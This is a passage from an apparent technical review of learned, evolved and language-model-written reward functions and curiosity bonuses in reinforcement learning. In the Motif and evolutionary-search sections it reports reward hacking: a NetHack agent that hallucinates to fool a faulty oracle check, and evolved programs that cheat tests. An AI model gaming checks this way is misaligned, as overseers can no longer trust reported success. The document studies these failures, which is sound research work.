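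In Empty Rooms, agents trained on the learned reward found and used the goal more efficiently than agents trained on the objective, alone or with a bonus for rarely visited squares. That bonus, and another for prediction errors, kept drawing agents away from the goal after they had found it. The learned reward stopped encouraging exploration once the agent found the goal, because every training lifetime had exactly one.

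Random ABC shows why a whole lifetime matters. A visit to A earns nothing on average, while a visit to C earns 0.25. But an agent that tries both and then sticks with the better one earns about 0.40 per episode, so visiting A early in life is worth the risk. In one lifetime, the rewards were 0.2 for A, −0.5 for B and 0.1 for C. The learned reward pointed the agent to A in the first episode, to whichever of A and C it had not yet tried in the second, and back to A from the third on. The result came close to a strategy Zheng and colleagues had written by hand as an upper bound.

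Key-Box has more than 3 billion states, because the agent, the key and the boxes start each episode in random places. Agents trained on the designer's objective never learned to open a box. Those trained on the learned reward came close to the best possible exploration, although the designer's objective gives no reward for the key itself.

In Non-stationary ABC, the learned reward turned negative a few episodes before each swap, penalising the agent for collecting the good object while the objective still rewarded it. This made the agent's policy more random, and the agent recovered faster after the swap than any of the baselines. The penalty helped only because the swaps came on a fixed schedule that the network could learn over many lifetimes.

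The baseline agents started each life with no knowledge of earlier ones, whereas the reward network had been trained with 200,000 updates, each averaged over 64 parallel lifetimes. The experiments therefore show that a reward can store useful knowledge, but not whether such a reward can be learned with little training.

Zheng and colleagues also tested variants of the method. A reward network that received only the current step, without the history, did much worse because it could not track which squares or objects the agent had already tried. Replacing lifetime return with episode return hurt performance in the three worlds with objects. An outer loop that optimizes only the current episode's return penalizes a disappointing visit to A, so it trains the reward to discourage the visits that improve later episodes.

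### New actions and a new learning algorithm

The same knowledge could also go into a policy, as in two existing methods. RL² trains a recurrent network that chooses actions directly from its whole history, and MAML learns a starting policy that adapts to a new task in a few updates. On the original tasks, RL² did better than the learned reward, mainly because its policy could navigate from the start. An agent with a learned reward starts out moving at random and has to learn everything from the rewards it receives, but it outperformed MAML and eventually caught up with RL².

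The ranking changed when Zheng and colleagues altered the agent. In Random ABC, they swapped left with right and up with down. Policies from RL² and MAML did poorly because they had learned to reach objects with the old controls, but new agents trained on the learned reward still learned well. New agents also learned well when they had four additional diagonal moves, and when they used Q-learning instead of the actor-critic algorithm, a form of policy gradient, that had trained the reward. The old policies could not be reused directly in either of these two cases. Zheng and colleagues attribute the reward's success to its capturing what to achieve, whereas a policy captures how to act. The reward depended on how the agent's state changed, and walking to A changes the state in the same way whichever action produces the movement.

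These tests changed the agent's controls and its learning algorithm, but object B was still bad, and the values of A and C still came from the same ranges. If B became the best object, the learned reward would probably steer new agents away from it, because visiting B had never been worthwhile in any training lifetime.

The network also received the objective's reward as an input throughout, including in the transfer tests. Without this input, it could not have distinguished which was better, and so could not have directed one agent to A and another to C. The rule for responding to the objective's reward carried over to the new agents, but the designer still had to supply that reward.

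### Correcting a faulty hint

Designers often have a hand-written bonus already and do not know whether it is any good. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, let the outer loop decide how far to trust it. The agent trains on

$$r_\phi(s,a) = \phi_1(s,a) + \phi_2(s) \, r_{\text{objective}}(s,a) + \phi_3(s) \, r_{\text{hint}}(s,a)$$

and the outer loop adjusts the three $\phi$ functions so that the trained agent does well on the objective alone. It can reduce the weight on a bad hint to zero in some states, or make it negative.

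Their method, BARFI, calculates the meta-gradient without tracing the agent's updates. It assumes that the inner loop runs until the policy stops changing, at parameters $\theta^*$, where the update $\Delta(\theta^*, \phi)$ is zero. If $\phi$ changes slightly, $\theta^*$ has to move just enough to keep the update at zero, which gives

$$\frac{\partial \theta^*}{\partial \phi} = -\left(\frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial \theta^*}\right)^{-1} \frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial \phi}$$

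The computer does not have to store the path that led to $\theta^*$, and a series approximation avoids calculating the inverse in full.

Many rewards, including one that ignores the hint, can lead to the same final policy. To choose among them, the outer loop also learns the agent's discount factor and is penalised for high values. This favours rewards that would work even for a short-sighted agent, because they reward good actions immediately.

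Gupta and colleagues tested good and bad hints on two classic control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and driving a weak car up a steep hill. The best possible scores are 500 for the pole and about 1 for the car.

| Hint | Objective plus hint | BARFI |
|---|---|---|
| Pole: imitate a good policy | 498.9 | 487.2 |
| Pole: imitate a bad policy | 9.0 | 475.5 |
| Car: imitate a good policy | 0.99 | 0.99 |
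| Car: drive fast | 0.63 | 0.90 |

When the hint was good, adding it directly to the objective worked as well as BARFI or slightly better, but with BARFI the designer did not need to know in advance whether the hint was good. In a grid world with 100 points for reaching the goal, one hint gave 50 points for each visit to the centre, which encourages an agent to circle there. BARFI learned to penalise entering the centre.

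The outer loop uses the designer's objective to correct the intrinsic reward, so a mistake in that objective would carry over into the learned reward.

### Learning from scores alone

Both methods of calculating a meta-gradient require knowledge of how the agent learns. *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards* (Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele, 2024) removes this requirement. It treats the reward network as a second agent, whose actions are the rewards it gives the first, and trains it by ordinary reinforcement learning on how well the first agent does over its lifetime. The first agent's learning is part of the second agent's environment. This method works with any learning algorithm and avoids second-order gradients, which take a lot of computation. However, its training signal is noisier, because it measures only how well a lifetime went and not which change to the reward would have improved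 it.

They tested it on a simulated robot arm, with lives of only 4,000 steps, or eight episodes. On reaching for a point, closing a door and pressing a button, agents with the learned reward succeeded more often than agents trained on a detailed hand-written reward. During these tests the reward network received only a success-or-failure signal, but the outer loop had used the hand-written reward as its objective while training the network. The learned reward worked just as well when the target, door or button was in a new position, but much worse on new kinds of task. After training on ten kinds, including opening doors and pushing pucks, it still improved random policies on five others, but success rates there were considerably lower than on the original ten.

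Language models are another case where tracing gradients through all of training is impractical. In *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) train a small language model to write reward formulas. Each formula combines a few fixed checks, such as whether the task succeeded and how good the early, middle and late steps were. They train a larger model using each formula as the reward, and the larger model's success rate on held-out tasks becomes the small model's reward.

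Models trained with a reward for success alone completed 29.7% of text-based household chores of two kinds that were absent from training. Models trained with an equal average of all the checks completed 30.5%. The success rate was 65.0% with the formula that the search found, and 76.4% when the search chose a new formula for each stage of training.

There was less to gain in mathematics. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a model rewarded only for correct answers scored 59.1%. Averaging in checks on the answer's format lowered this to 54.9%, while the learned formula raised it to 60.5%. On GSM8K, a set of simpler problems, the researchers also reversed one check so that it penalised correct formatting. The small model learned to give that check a negative weight, which undid the reversal.

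*RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (Singh, Sredharan and colleagues, 2026) applies the two loops to written criticism instead of a numerical reward. One language model attempts a problem, a second model, the critic, comments on the attempt, and the first tries again. The critic is rewarded if the new answer is correct. On 500 of the MATH problems, accuracy was 36.6% with ordinary reinforcement learning, 39.6% when an untrained critic's comments were added, and 46.6% when the critic was trained. Both models train on the objective itself, so the critic helps without giving the first model anything else to maximise.

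### From learned rewards to learned algorithms

A reward is only one part of a learning algorithm, and researchers soon applied meta-gradients to the rest. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) aims to learn the update rule, which determines how an agent changes in response to experience. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) summarises a much larger version, published in *Nature* in 2025. In this version, a single network defines how all agents in a large population learn, each in its own environment, and a meta-gradient adjusts the network to improve their performance.

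The rule learned on 57 Atari games outperformed or matched the best hand-designed algorithms on several benchmarks. It also worked in kinds of games that were not used in training, and training on more varied environments improved it further. These results are far stronger evidence of generality than results from four grid worlds.

However, a learned update rule is harder to examine than a learned reward for a designer who wants to know what an agent is aiming at. The agents still receive the objective's reward, but the network determines how that reward affects their updates. The agents also make predictions whose meaning is not fixed in advance. Oh and colleagues had to work out afterwards that some of these predictions anticipate large rewards and changes in how random the policy will be.

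### Truncation, weak signals and cost

Cutting off the meta-gradient biases the result. In Key-Box, a lifetime can last 500,000 steps, with a policy update every 16 steps, or about 31,000 updates. The meta-gradient covers only five of them. The lifetime value function estimates what an action will lead to later in the lifetime, but it can't restore the missing part of the gradient, which is the effect of the current reward on how the policy develops after those five updates. A reward that slows the agent down at first but helps it fifty updates later therefore gets too little credit.

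Theoretical work often avoids this problem by assumption. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) evaluates the outer objective at an optimal policy for the current reward, which real training rarely reaches. Black-box methods also have a cut-off. In the household chores, Cheng and colleagues judged each formula after 40 passes through the training tasks, then used the best one for 100. This procedure could select a formula that helps early in training but does harm later.

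When the agent rarely achieves the objective, the outer loop has little to learn from, just as the agent does. The forager in the worked example initially opened the box half the time. If it had opened the box once in a thousand tries, the meta-gradient would have been 0.000004 instead of 0.25. Pappalardo and colleagues avoided this problem by using the detailed hand-written reward in the outer loop. Devidze's *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) has the agent learn its own reward as it goes and adds bonuses for exploration.

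The methods need different amounts of memory and computation. Storing every policy update takes more memory the longer the gradient runs, and Gupta and colleagues advise against the version of their method that does this. Cheng and colleagues don't store policy updates, but they train a complete model for every formula. Their search for a household reward tries eight formulas in each of 16 rounds, so it takes 128 training runs before the final one. A designer can spread that computation over many later agents if they use the same reward, so it matters how far the reward transfers.

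There is little evidence on which method gives the best results for the resources it uses. Pappalardo and colleagues left a direct comparison with meta-gradients to future work, and Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, described a severe lack of comparisons across the field.

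## Rewards found by evolution or written by language models

A reward can also be a short program, for example one that adds a point for each meal unless the agent is thirsty. A designer can search for such programs by making altered copies of one, training an agent on each copy and keeping the rewards whose agents do best. The changes can be random, as in biological evolution, or written by a language model. How well the resulting reward serves the designer depends mostly on the test used to select rewards. That test varies widely between methods, and in one system from November 2026 it doesn't include the designer's task.

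### Inheriting and mutating a reward

An evolutionary search repeats four steps:

1. A new agent inherits its parent's reward.
2. It learns under that reward for a lifetime.
3. The higher its fitness, the more offspring it has.
4. Each child receives a slightly altered, or mutated, copy of the reward.

Bai, Cheng and Jin (2023), in *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, describe such methods as an outer loop of evolution around an inner loop of learning. They call a method Darwinian if each generation learns from scratch and Lamarckian if children also inherit what their parents learned. Darwinian methods are slower because they discard experience, but they are a cleaner test of a reward because a child that starts with a random policy needs a reward it can learn from.

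*Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) applied the loop to Singh and colleagues' grid, in which an agent cannot eat while thirsty. PushGP, a genetic-programming system, evolved rewards in a programming language that can express any computable function. Each reward's fitness was the number of steps on which the agent was not hungry, over a range of food and water locations.

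When the programs received only the agent's hunger and thirst, the best one beat the best reward from Singh and colleagues' exhaustive search, which had tried only a coarse set of values. Adding the agent's position made the space of programs much larger. The evolutionary search fell behind until about the tenth generation, then found a slightly better reward. Adding random numbers as inputs slowed it only a little, so evolution could select the inputs that the reward should depend on, at least in this small grid.

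Niekum wanted rewards that turn the task into a different, easier one with a closely related solution. *Shaping* rewards that provably leave the best policy unchanged can't do this, and an agent eventually "learns away" their effect. According to *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, a search might be particularly useful when the agent faces a range of environments, when its environment changes over time, or when its life is short.

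### Evolution without a fitness score

Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, did not calculate fitness at all. Their simulated agents, usually between 130 and 150 at a time, hunt for food on a flat surface. Eating adds energy, while living and moving use it up. An agent with more energy is less likely to die at each step and more likely to have a child. The child receives 40% of its parent's energy, a random policy and a mutated copy of its parent's reward:

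$$r_t = w_{\text{food}} \, n_t + 0.01 \, w_{\text{move}} \, |a_t|$$

Here $n_t$ is the number of food items the agent eats at step $t$ and $|a_t|$ is how hard it drives its motors. The two weights start near zero and evolve between −10 and 10.

After 300 to 400 generations, the food weight was positive for almost all agents in all five runs, and usually above 4. The movement weight became slightly negative in three runs, which saves energy, and strongly positive in the other two. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that a reward for moving gives newborn agents something to learn from before their first meal, though it makes experienced ones waste energy.

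Mutation alone would eventually spread both weights towards the ends of their range, so a large weight does not by itself show that a reward is useful. The evidence for the food weight is convincing because that weight moved in the same direction in every run.

The results also depended on the environment. In a smaller world, where agents ate about 4.5 times as much per step, the food weight barely rose above zero. Food was so easy to find that a better reward made little difference to survival. When the food moved from corner to corner, the movement weight was mostly negative in all five runs, although agents ate about as much as in the standard world.

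In another version, some of the food was poisonous and took away roughly half as much energy as normal food provides. In most runs, agents evolved a positive reward for eating it. They had a larger reward for normal food and still took in enough energy to survive and reproduce. This kind of selection corrects a reward only when the mistake reduces reproduction enough, so an evolved reward can include parts that lower fitness.

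### A target that moves

Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, call a reward *aligned with evolution* when maximising it leads to maximising the agent's fitness. They define the optimally aligned reward as in the optimal reward problem, but count the policies of all the other agents as part of an agent's environment. If only one agent learns, its environment and its best reward stay fixed. If the others learn and evolve too, the environment and the best reward change with them, so evolution has no fixed point to converge on.

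For example, suppose most agents in a population like Kanagawa and Doya's stay close to where they were born. A mutant that enjoys moving can reach food nobody else has touched, so it has many descendants. Once most of the population roams, little untouched food is left, and a reward that leads agents to save energy may do better. So a reward that was aligned with fitness as it spread can become misaligned because most agents now have it.

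Abrantes and colleagues avoid the problem by giving agents a fixed reward for the survival and reproduction of their genes, including copies in relatives. They argue that this reward is always aligned, though not necessarily optimal. This approach works only in a simulation, where the program can supply the reward from outside the agent.

### Reward programs selected by a task score

A language model can read a program and propose a sensible change, whereas random changes often break it. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, gave GPT-4 the source code of a simulated robot's environment and a description of the task, and asked it for 16 reward programs. They trained a policy on each program and scored the policy with a function $F$ that measured success at the task. GPT-4 then received the best program, with a summary of how each part of the reward and the task score had changed during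 training, and wrote 16 more. Each run had five rounds and each task had five runs, for 400 candidates per task.

Eureka therefore selected rewards by the designer's objective, as in the optimal reward problem. Its rewards matched or beat rewards written by experts on 24 of 29 tasks, even though the training settings had been tuned for the experts' rewards. Without the summary of the training run, scores on one group of tasks fell by 28.6% on average. A few of the best rewards correlated negatively with the experts' rewards but still led to much better scores.

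Two rounds of Eureka also did better than 32 first attempts, so Ma and colleagues called the evolutionary search indispensable. Such searches may not be indispensable in general. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) reports that independent attempts can often match an evolutionary search while the language model processes a fraction of the text.

The selection could be only as good as $F$. In one experiment, people gave written comments on how a humanoid robot ran, and GPT-4 used them to revise the reward. The resulting robot ran slightly slower than the one trained with the reward Eureka had selected by score, but its gait was steadier and safer, and most of the 20 people who compared videos of the two preferred it.

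Later systems kept much of this design. *R^2E* (2026) also generates 16 candidate rewards in each of five rounds. *RF-Agent* (2026) arranges the candidates in a tree, but its prompts still include training results and an instruction to write a reward that achieves a higher task score.

### Rewards from a language model's preferences

Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, used a language model's judgements about events instead of its code. They worked with NetHack, a game where the player explores a randomly generated dungeon and often sees short messages describing events, such as "The door opens." They collected messages from agents that had trained on the game's score, then asked the language model Llama 2 which message in each of 500,000 pairs was better. They prompted it to favour players who raise their score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going deeper.

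They then fitted a reward $r$ to these preferences, so that the probability of preferring message $a$ to message $b$ was

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}}$$

Messages in the less preferred half give no reward, and the reward for any other message shrinks quickly when it recurs within a game. This reduction was essential because, without it, agents got stuck trying to use armour and weapons that their action set didn't let them use.

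An agent trained only on this reward scored higher than one trained on the score, and an agent trained on a mix of the two scored highest. The agent with the learned reward also played more like a person. The score gives an agent a reason to kill its pet, and agents trained on it did so 99.4% of the time, compared with 33.4% for agents trained only on the learned reward.

Llama 2 evaluated the messages before training began, and the reward stayed fixed after that. The procedure did not select rewards based on how the resulting agents behaved.

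### Misalignment by composition

The trouble appeared in a harder task, in which an agent receives a reward of 50 for finding the oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. No earlier method had made meaningful progress without human demonstrations. With the learned reward added to the task's own reward, the agent succeeded about 30% of the time.

Klissarov and colleagues examined how the agent did so and found that it almost never went below the first level. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen, then killed and ate it. A hallucinating player sees monsters as other characters. The agent then found another monster and avoided attacking it, even if the monster attacked first. If the agent survived long enough, the monster eventually looked like the oracle, and the program that checked the task recorded a success.

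Klissarov and colleagues call this *misalignment by composition*, where an agent behaves acceptably when trained on either of two rewards separately but becomes misaligned when trained on their sum. Here, the learned reward alone encouraged careful, exploratory play, and the task's reward alone did not lead the agent to the trick.

However, the task's check was faulty from the start, because it counted a hallucinated oracle as a real one. An agent trained on the task's reward alone was too weak to exploit this. When an agent was trained on both rewards, the learned reward taught it to survive and fight, and the task's reward led it to use those skills on the mold. Neither testing each reward separately nor looking only at the success rate with both would have revealed the problem.

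Either of two changes got rid of the trick. When the check required the agent to be sober, an agent trained with the same method still found the oracle, though less often. When the researchers instead reworded the prompt to Llama 2, keeping almost the same meaning, the agent learned to go down and find the real oracle even with the faulty check. The two prompts had led to similar results when the objective was the game's score, so the difference here could not have been predicted from that test.

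### Rewards that only have to be mastered

In Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, the aim is to produce a varied collection of behaviours for tasks that nobody has specified yet. Each member of the population is a pair, a reward program $R_i$ and a policy $\pi_i$ trained on it. In every generation, the system runs every policy under every reward and records the average return in a *cross-fitness matrix*:

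$$F[i,j] = \text{return of policy } \pi_i \text{ under reward } R_j$$

A pair survives if its policy scores at least as well on its own reward as every other policy in the population, and better than random actions:

$$F[i,i] = \max_k F[k,i] \quad \text{and} \quad F[i,i] > F[\text{random},i]$$

Three foragers are in the corridor with the food box and the empty box. The first was trained with a reward for meals, the second with a reward for opening lids, and the third with the sum of the two, but the third has not finished learning. The columns show how much each forager would earn under each reward.

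| Policy trained on | Meals | Lids opened | Meals plus lids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meals | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Lids opened | 0 | 990 | 990 |
| Meals plus lids | 400 | 400 | 800 |

The first two pairs survive because each policy has the highest number in its own column. The third is eliminated because both other policies score higher on its reward. The survivors therefore include a forager that never eats, but not the one that eats 400 meals.

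After selection, a language model called the Planner receives the survivors and the matrix. It chooses which rewards to alter or combine, or requests a new one. A second language model, the Mutator, writes the programs. The system trains a new policy from scratch on each new reward and keeps the surviving policies fixed.

The Planner also receives a measure of behavioural diversity. The system first rescales each column of the matrix to run from 0 to 1, so that each policy's row becomes a profile of what it is good at. Diversity is the average, over all pairs of policies, of 1 minus the cosine similarity between their profiles. The three foragers would score 0.58. Specialist quality is the average of each policy's rescaled score on its own reward.

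Bolouri and colleagues ran Habitats three times, with different random seeds, in each of four environments: a card game with no built-in goal and three standard simulated bodies (a pole on a cart, a one-legged hopper and a running "cheetah"). They compared it with two simpler versions. Direct Mutation sends surviving rewards to the Mutator without a Planner, and Independent Generation writes new rewards without using parents.

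They also tested whether the behaviours were useful for ten card tasks fixed in advance and kept out of the evolutionary search. They drew 15 surviving policies from each run, froze them and trained a controller to choose which policy should act at each step. The win rates below compare this controller with a policy trained from scratch on the task for 20,000 episodes. A tie counts as half a win, so 50% means equal performance.

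| | Final quality | Final diversity | Win rate, 5,000 episodes | Win rate, 10,000 episodes | Win rate, 20,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitats | 0.85 | 0.38 | 47% | 62% | 62% |
| Direct Mutation | 0.82 | 0.22 | 48% | 53% | 57% |
| Independent Generation | 0.75 | 0.16 | 37% | 47% | 47% |

Habitats ended with 1.8 times the diversity of Direct Mutation and 2.5 times that of Independent Generation. It had the highest final diversity in all four environments and kept this lead in longer runs with much more training for each robot policy. Bolouri and colleagues acknowledge that the measure compares each method's policies using rewards generated by that method, so the three methods' scores are not on a common scale.

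The advantage is smaller on the card tasks, which provide a shared test. After 10,000 episodes, Habitats led Direct Mutation by about 8 percentage points, less than the 10 points gained by winning one more of the ten tasks. The comparison with training from scratch also leaves out the 20,000 episodes of training that each of the library's 15 policies had already received. That training is worthwhile only if a designer reuses the library for many tasks.

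The tasks were new to the system, but some resembled what it had invented. For example, one required two equal cards around a different one, and evolution had independently produced a reward for the same pattern.

### No task in the selection

A reward survives in Habitats if an agent can learn it and no other agent in the population does better on it. The robot environments come with standard tasks, such as balancing the pole and running forward, but the system discards their rewards, so the designer's task doesn't affect which rewards survive. One surviving reward was for letting the pole hang down while the cart moved along the track, which counts as failure in the standard task. Another taught the cheetah to gallop backwards.

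People still influenced which rewards the language models proposed, because they wrote prompts requesting simple and interesting objectives and giving examples, such as running backwards for the cheetah. This affected which rewards entered the population, but not which ones survived in it.

The competition can also remove behaviours that a designer would want to keep. In one run of the card game, a policy trained on an arithmetic puzzle outscored four specialists on the specialists' own rewards, including one for putting cards in ascending order. The competition removed all four, and the range of behaviours narrowed until the Planner and Mutator introduced new objectives.

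Habitats is not meant to preserve a designer's objective, so none of this makes it a failed attempt to do so. Bolouri and colleagues recommend ordinary training when a designer has one known task. Their system uses the objective only after the behaviours exist, when the controller learns which of them to use.

### What selection measures, and how often

The methods differ most clearly in what a reward has to achieve to survive, and in how often anything checks.

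| Method | What selection measures | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Niekum | Steps without hunger, across many environments | After agents have lived with each candidate reward |
| Kanagawa and Doya | Nothing directly; energy affects births and deaths | At every step of life |
| Ma and colleagues | The trained policy's score on the task | After training on each candidate, over five rounds |
| Klissarov and colleagues | A language model's preference between two messages | Once, before the agent trains |
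| Bolouri and colleagues | Whether a policy is the best in the population at its own reward | Once per generation, for 6 or 15 generations |

Testing rewards often does not make up for testing them with a poor measure. Kanagawa and Doya's agents were under constant selection through births and deaths, yet a reward for eating poison persisted because the poison did too little harm. If Ma and colleagues' method had searched for NetHack rewards using the faulty oracle check as its score, it would have favoured rewards that taught agents to hallucinate, and each further round could have produced rewards that taught this more effectively.

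Evolution can also spread a single error widely. When language models evolve programs to solve algorithmic problems, one program that cheats its way to a high score can become the parent of most later programs. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes this risk and proposes that a separate language-model agent read each program that passes the test and bar any that cheat from becoming parents.

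*Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a language model to write 50 rewards for training another language model. It tries each in a run of only 500 training steps and ranks them by their scores on the test set. The short runs save computation but favour rewards that help early, as Cheng and colleagues' cut-off does. Choosing the winner by its test score also biases that score upward as an estimate of how well the reward will do on new problems.

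## Curiosity bonuses and how they pull an agent off its task

Many designers add a ready-made bonus for exploring instead of searching for a reward. The bonus might be a small reward for each new place the agent reaches. The same formula can be used on any task, and it gives the agent something to learn from before it has ever achieved the objective. A weight $w$ scales these *curiosity bonuses* in the mixed reward, and it is often the only part the designer fits to the task. Whether the agent does the task depends largely on that weight and on whether the bonus fades as the agent learns.

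### Five bonuses

In the table, the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and arrives in state $s'$.

| Bonus | Formula | Does it fade? |
|---|---|---|
| Visit count | $1/\sqrt{N(s')}$ | Yes, if the agent can recognise states it has visited |
| Prediction error | $\lVert f(s,a) - \phi(s') \rVert^2$ | Only where the outcome is predictable |
| Random network distillation | $\lVert \hat{g}(s') - g(s') \rVert^2$ | Yes, but slowly if new images keep coming |
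| Information gain | $\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\theta \mid D') \,\Vert\, p(\theta \mid D)\big)$ | Yes, even on noise |
| Empowerment | $\max_{p(a)} I(a; s' \mid s)$ | No |

$N(s')$ is the number of visits so far, so the hundredth visit earns a tenth as much as the first. On a video game's screen almost every image is new, and plain counts stay at one. Researchers therefore use *pseudo-counts*, which come from a model of how probable each image is. If the model gives an image probability $\rho$ before training on it once more and $\rho'$ afterwards, the pseudo-count is

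$$\hat{N} = \frac{\rho \, (1-\rho')}{\rho' - \rho}$$

If the probability the model assigns to an image rises from 0.01 to 0.02, the count is about 1, but if it rises only to 0.0101, the count is about 99, because a familiar image hardly changes the model.

A network $f$ learns to predict the next state, usually as a short list of features $\phi(s')$ instead of raw pixels. The prediction-error bonus is the size of the network's prediction error.

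*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) replaces the next state with a deterministic prediction target. A network $g$ has fixed random parameters, and a second network $\hat{g}$ learns to reproduce its output on the states the agent visits. The prediction error, which serves as the bonus, is large on unfamiliar states and shrinks with training. But if the networks receive the screen image and the screen shows static, each image is a new input, and the bonus takes much longer to shrink.

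Information gain measures how much new data changes the agent's beliefs about its environment. $D$ is the data so far, $D'$ adds the latest observation, and $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the agent's model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the beliefs do not change.

Unlike the other bonuses, empowerment doesn't reward learning. It measures how much control the agent has over what happens next, defined as the most information its choice of action can carry about the next state. Midway between the two boxes in the corridor, the forager can bring about three different states (one square left, one square right, or no change), so its empowerment there is $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6 bits, throughout its life.

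### The weight at which an agent abandons its task

Suppose a forager needs 20 steps to obtain each meal, which earns a reward of 1, and a television showing static stands beside it. Watching the static earns a prediction-error bonus of $b$ per step for ever, since nobody can learn to predict static. Over a long life, foraging earns $1/20$ per step and watching earns $wb$. The best policy is to watch whenever

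$$w > \frac{1}{20\,b}$$

With $b = 0.5$, the critical weight is 0.1. At a weight of 0.09 the best policy eats 50 meals every 1,000 steps, and at 0.11 it eats none. A designer who raises the weight gradually therefore sees no warning in the best policy before it changes completely.

Discounting lowers the critical weight, because the static earns its bonus at once and the meal comes 20 steps later. It becomes

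$$w^* = \frac{(1-\gamma)\,\gamma^{19}}{b\,(1-\gamma^{20})}$$

which is about 0.09 for $\gamma = 0.99$ and 0.03 for $\gamma = 0.9$. In the corridor with the empty box, the far-sighted forager was the one that left its food. Here a short-sighted forager leaves at a third of the weight.

A bonus that fades delays the task but doesn't prevent it. If watching the television earned a visit-count bonus instead, it would stop being worthwhile once $w/\sqrt{N}$ fell below 0.05. That takes $400w^2$ steps, which is 400 at a weight of 1 and 4 at a weight of 0.1. The delays add up across novel things, so ten thousand such things at a weight of 1 would take 4 million steps.

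Real agents respond similarly to the weight. *Temporal Difference Uncertainties as a Signal for Exploration* (2020) compared weights of 0.1, 1 and 2 on Atari games, and the higher weights left the exploring agents "uninterested" in the score. The effect was weaker on games that need a lot of exploration.

### The noisy television

According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the prediction-error bonus in 1991 and, in the same year, proposed fixing its problem with static by rewarding the fall in prediction errors over time instead of the errors themselves.

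In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 environments, rewarding them only for prediction error. When the predictions used features that capture what the agent's actions affect, the agents scored higher than random play on 75% of the Atari games. In Breakout, where a ball knocks out bricks, each hit leaves a more complicated pattern of bricks, so an agent that seeks unpredictable patterns also scores points. The researchers suggest that game designers lay out their games so that seeking novelty leads players forward. On a few games, including Ice Hockey, curious agents did worse than random ones.

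They then built a maze of nine rooms with a reward only at the goal, in the room furthest from the start. Agents trained on this reward alone never found the goal, while those that also received the curiosity bonus typically learned to reach it every time. When the researchers added a television to the maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel, learning slowed drastically, although some agents did learn to reach the goal consistently after much longer training.

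A similar problem arose by accident in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects keys and treasure in a large building and points are rare. The games in the random network distillation experiments sometimes repeated the agent's last action at random. An agent with a prediction-error bonus learned to move back and forth between two rooms because it could not predict whether its next step would cross the boundary. It averaged 400 points, compared with 2,497 for an agent without a bonus and 8,152 for one with random network distillation.

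The random-network bonus distracted agents too. Once an agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often began jumping back and forth over a moving skull, a behavior Burda and colleagues call "dancing with skulls". They suggest that dangerous situations stay novel because the agent rarely survives long enough to see much of them.

### One game and sixty games

Montezuma's Revenge became the standard test for curiosity bonuses, and researchers tuned their methods on it. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) checked whether the gains carried over to other Atari games. They added four bonuses (two kinds of pseudo-count, prediction error and random network distillation) to the same strong agent, Rainbow, and compared them with *ε-greedy* exploration, in which the agent occasionally acts at random.

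On Montezuma's Revenge, all four bonuses beat ε-greedy, and three of them reached nearly 5,000 points. They made no visible difference on five of the six other games with rare rewards, and on the sixth, Gravitar, ε-greedy did clearly better. Across all 60 games, the bonuses hurt about as much as they helped. After 50 million frames, one pseudo-count bonus had raised the score on Seaquest from about 4,900 to 19,200 and cut the score on Robotank from 62 to 5.

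Tuning the bonuses on five easier games did not help on other easy games. Extending training to a billion frames did not help on the hard games, except for random network distillation on Montezuma's Revenge.

The agent's ability probably explains part of this. On Venture, another game with rare rewards, the agent in the random-network experiments scored 0 without a bonus and 1,859 with one. After 50 million frames, Rainbow scored 1,460 with ε-greedy and 1,435 with the random-network bonus. The two experiments differ in training length and other settings, but they fit Sorg and colleagues' finding in grid environments that a better agent had less to gain from a different reward. Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest that Rainbow already gets the bonus's benefit by replaying its rare successes more often.

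### Adjusting the weight and rewarding progress

Later researchers worked on both the bonus's weight and its formula. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) lets the agent adjust the weight during training. It trains one policy on the objective alone and another on the mixed reward. The weight on the objective rises when the mixed policy earns less of the objective than the other policy, and falls when it earns more. The method matched the better of ordinary training with and without the bonus, both on Montezuma's Revenge, where the bonus helps, and on James Bond, where it hurts. However, the comparison uses the best objective-only policy found so far, so it cannot detect when the bonus distracts the agent from rewards that neither policy has found.

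Schmidhuber's remedy had been too expensive to compute for large environments. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, made it cheaper by training a second network to estimate how wrong the previous version of the prediction model would have been:

$$r_{\text{progress}} = \text{expected log error of the old model} - \text{log error of the new model}$$

Both models predict static equally badly, so the bonus averages zero almost from the start. Under simplifying assumptions, the bonus is zero exactly when the information gain is zero.

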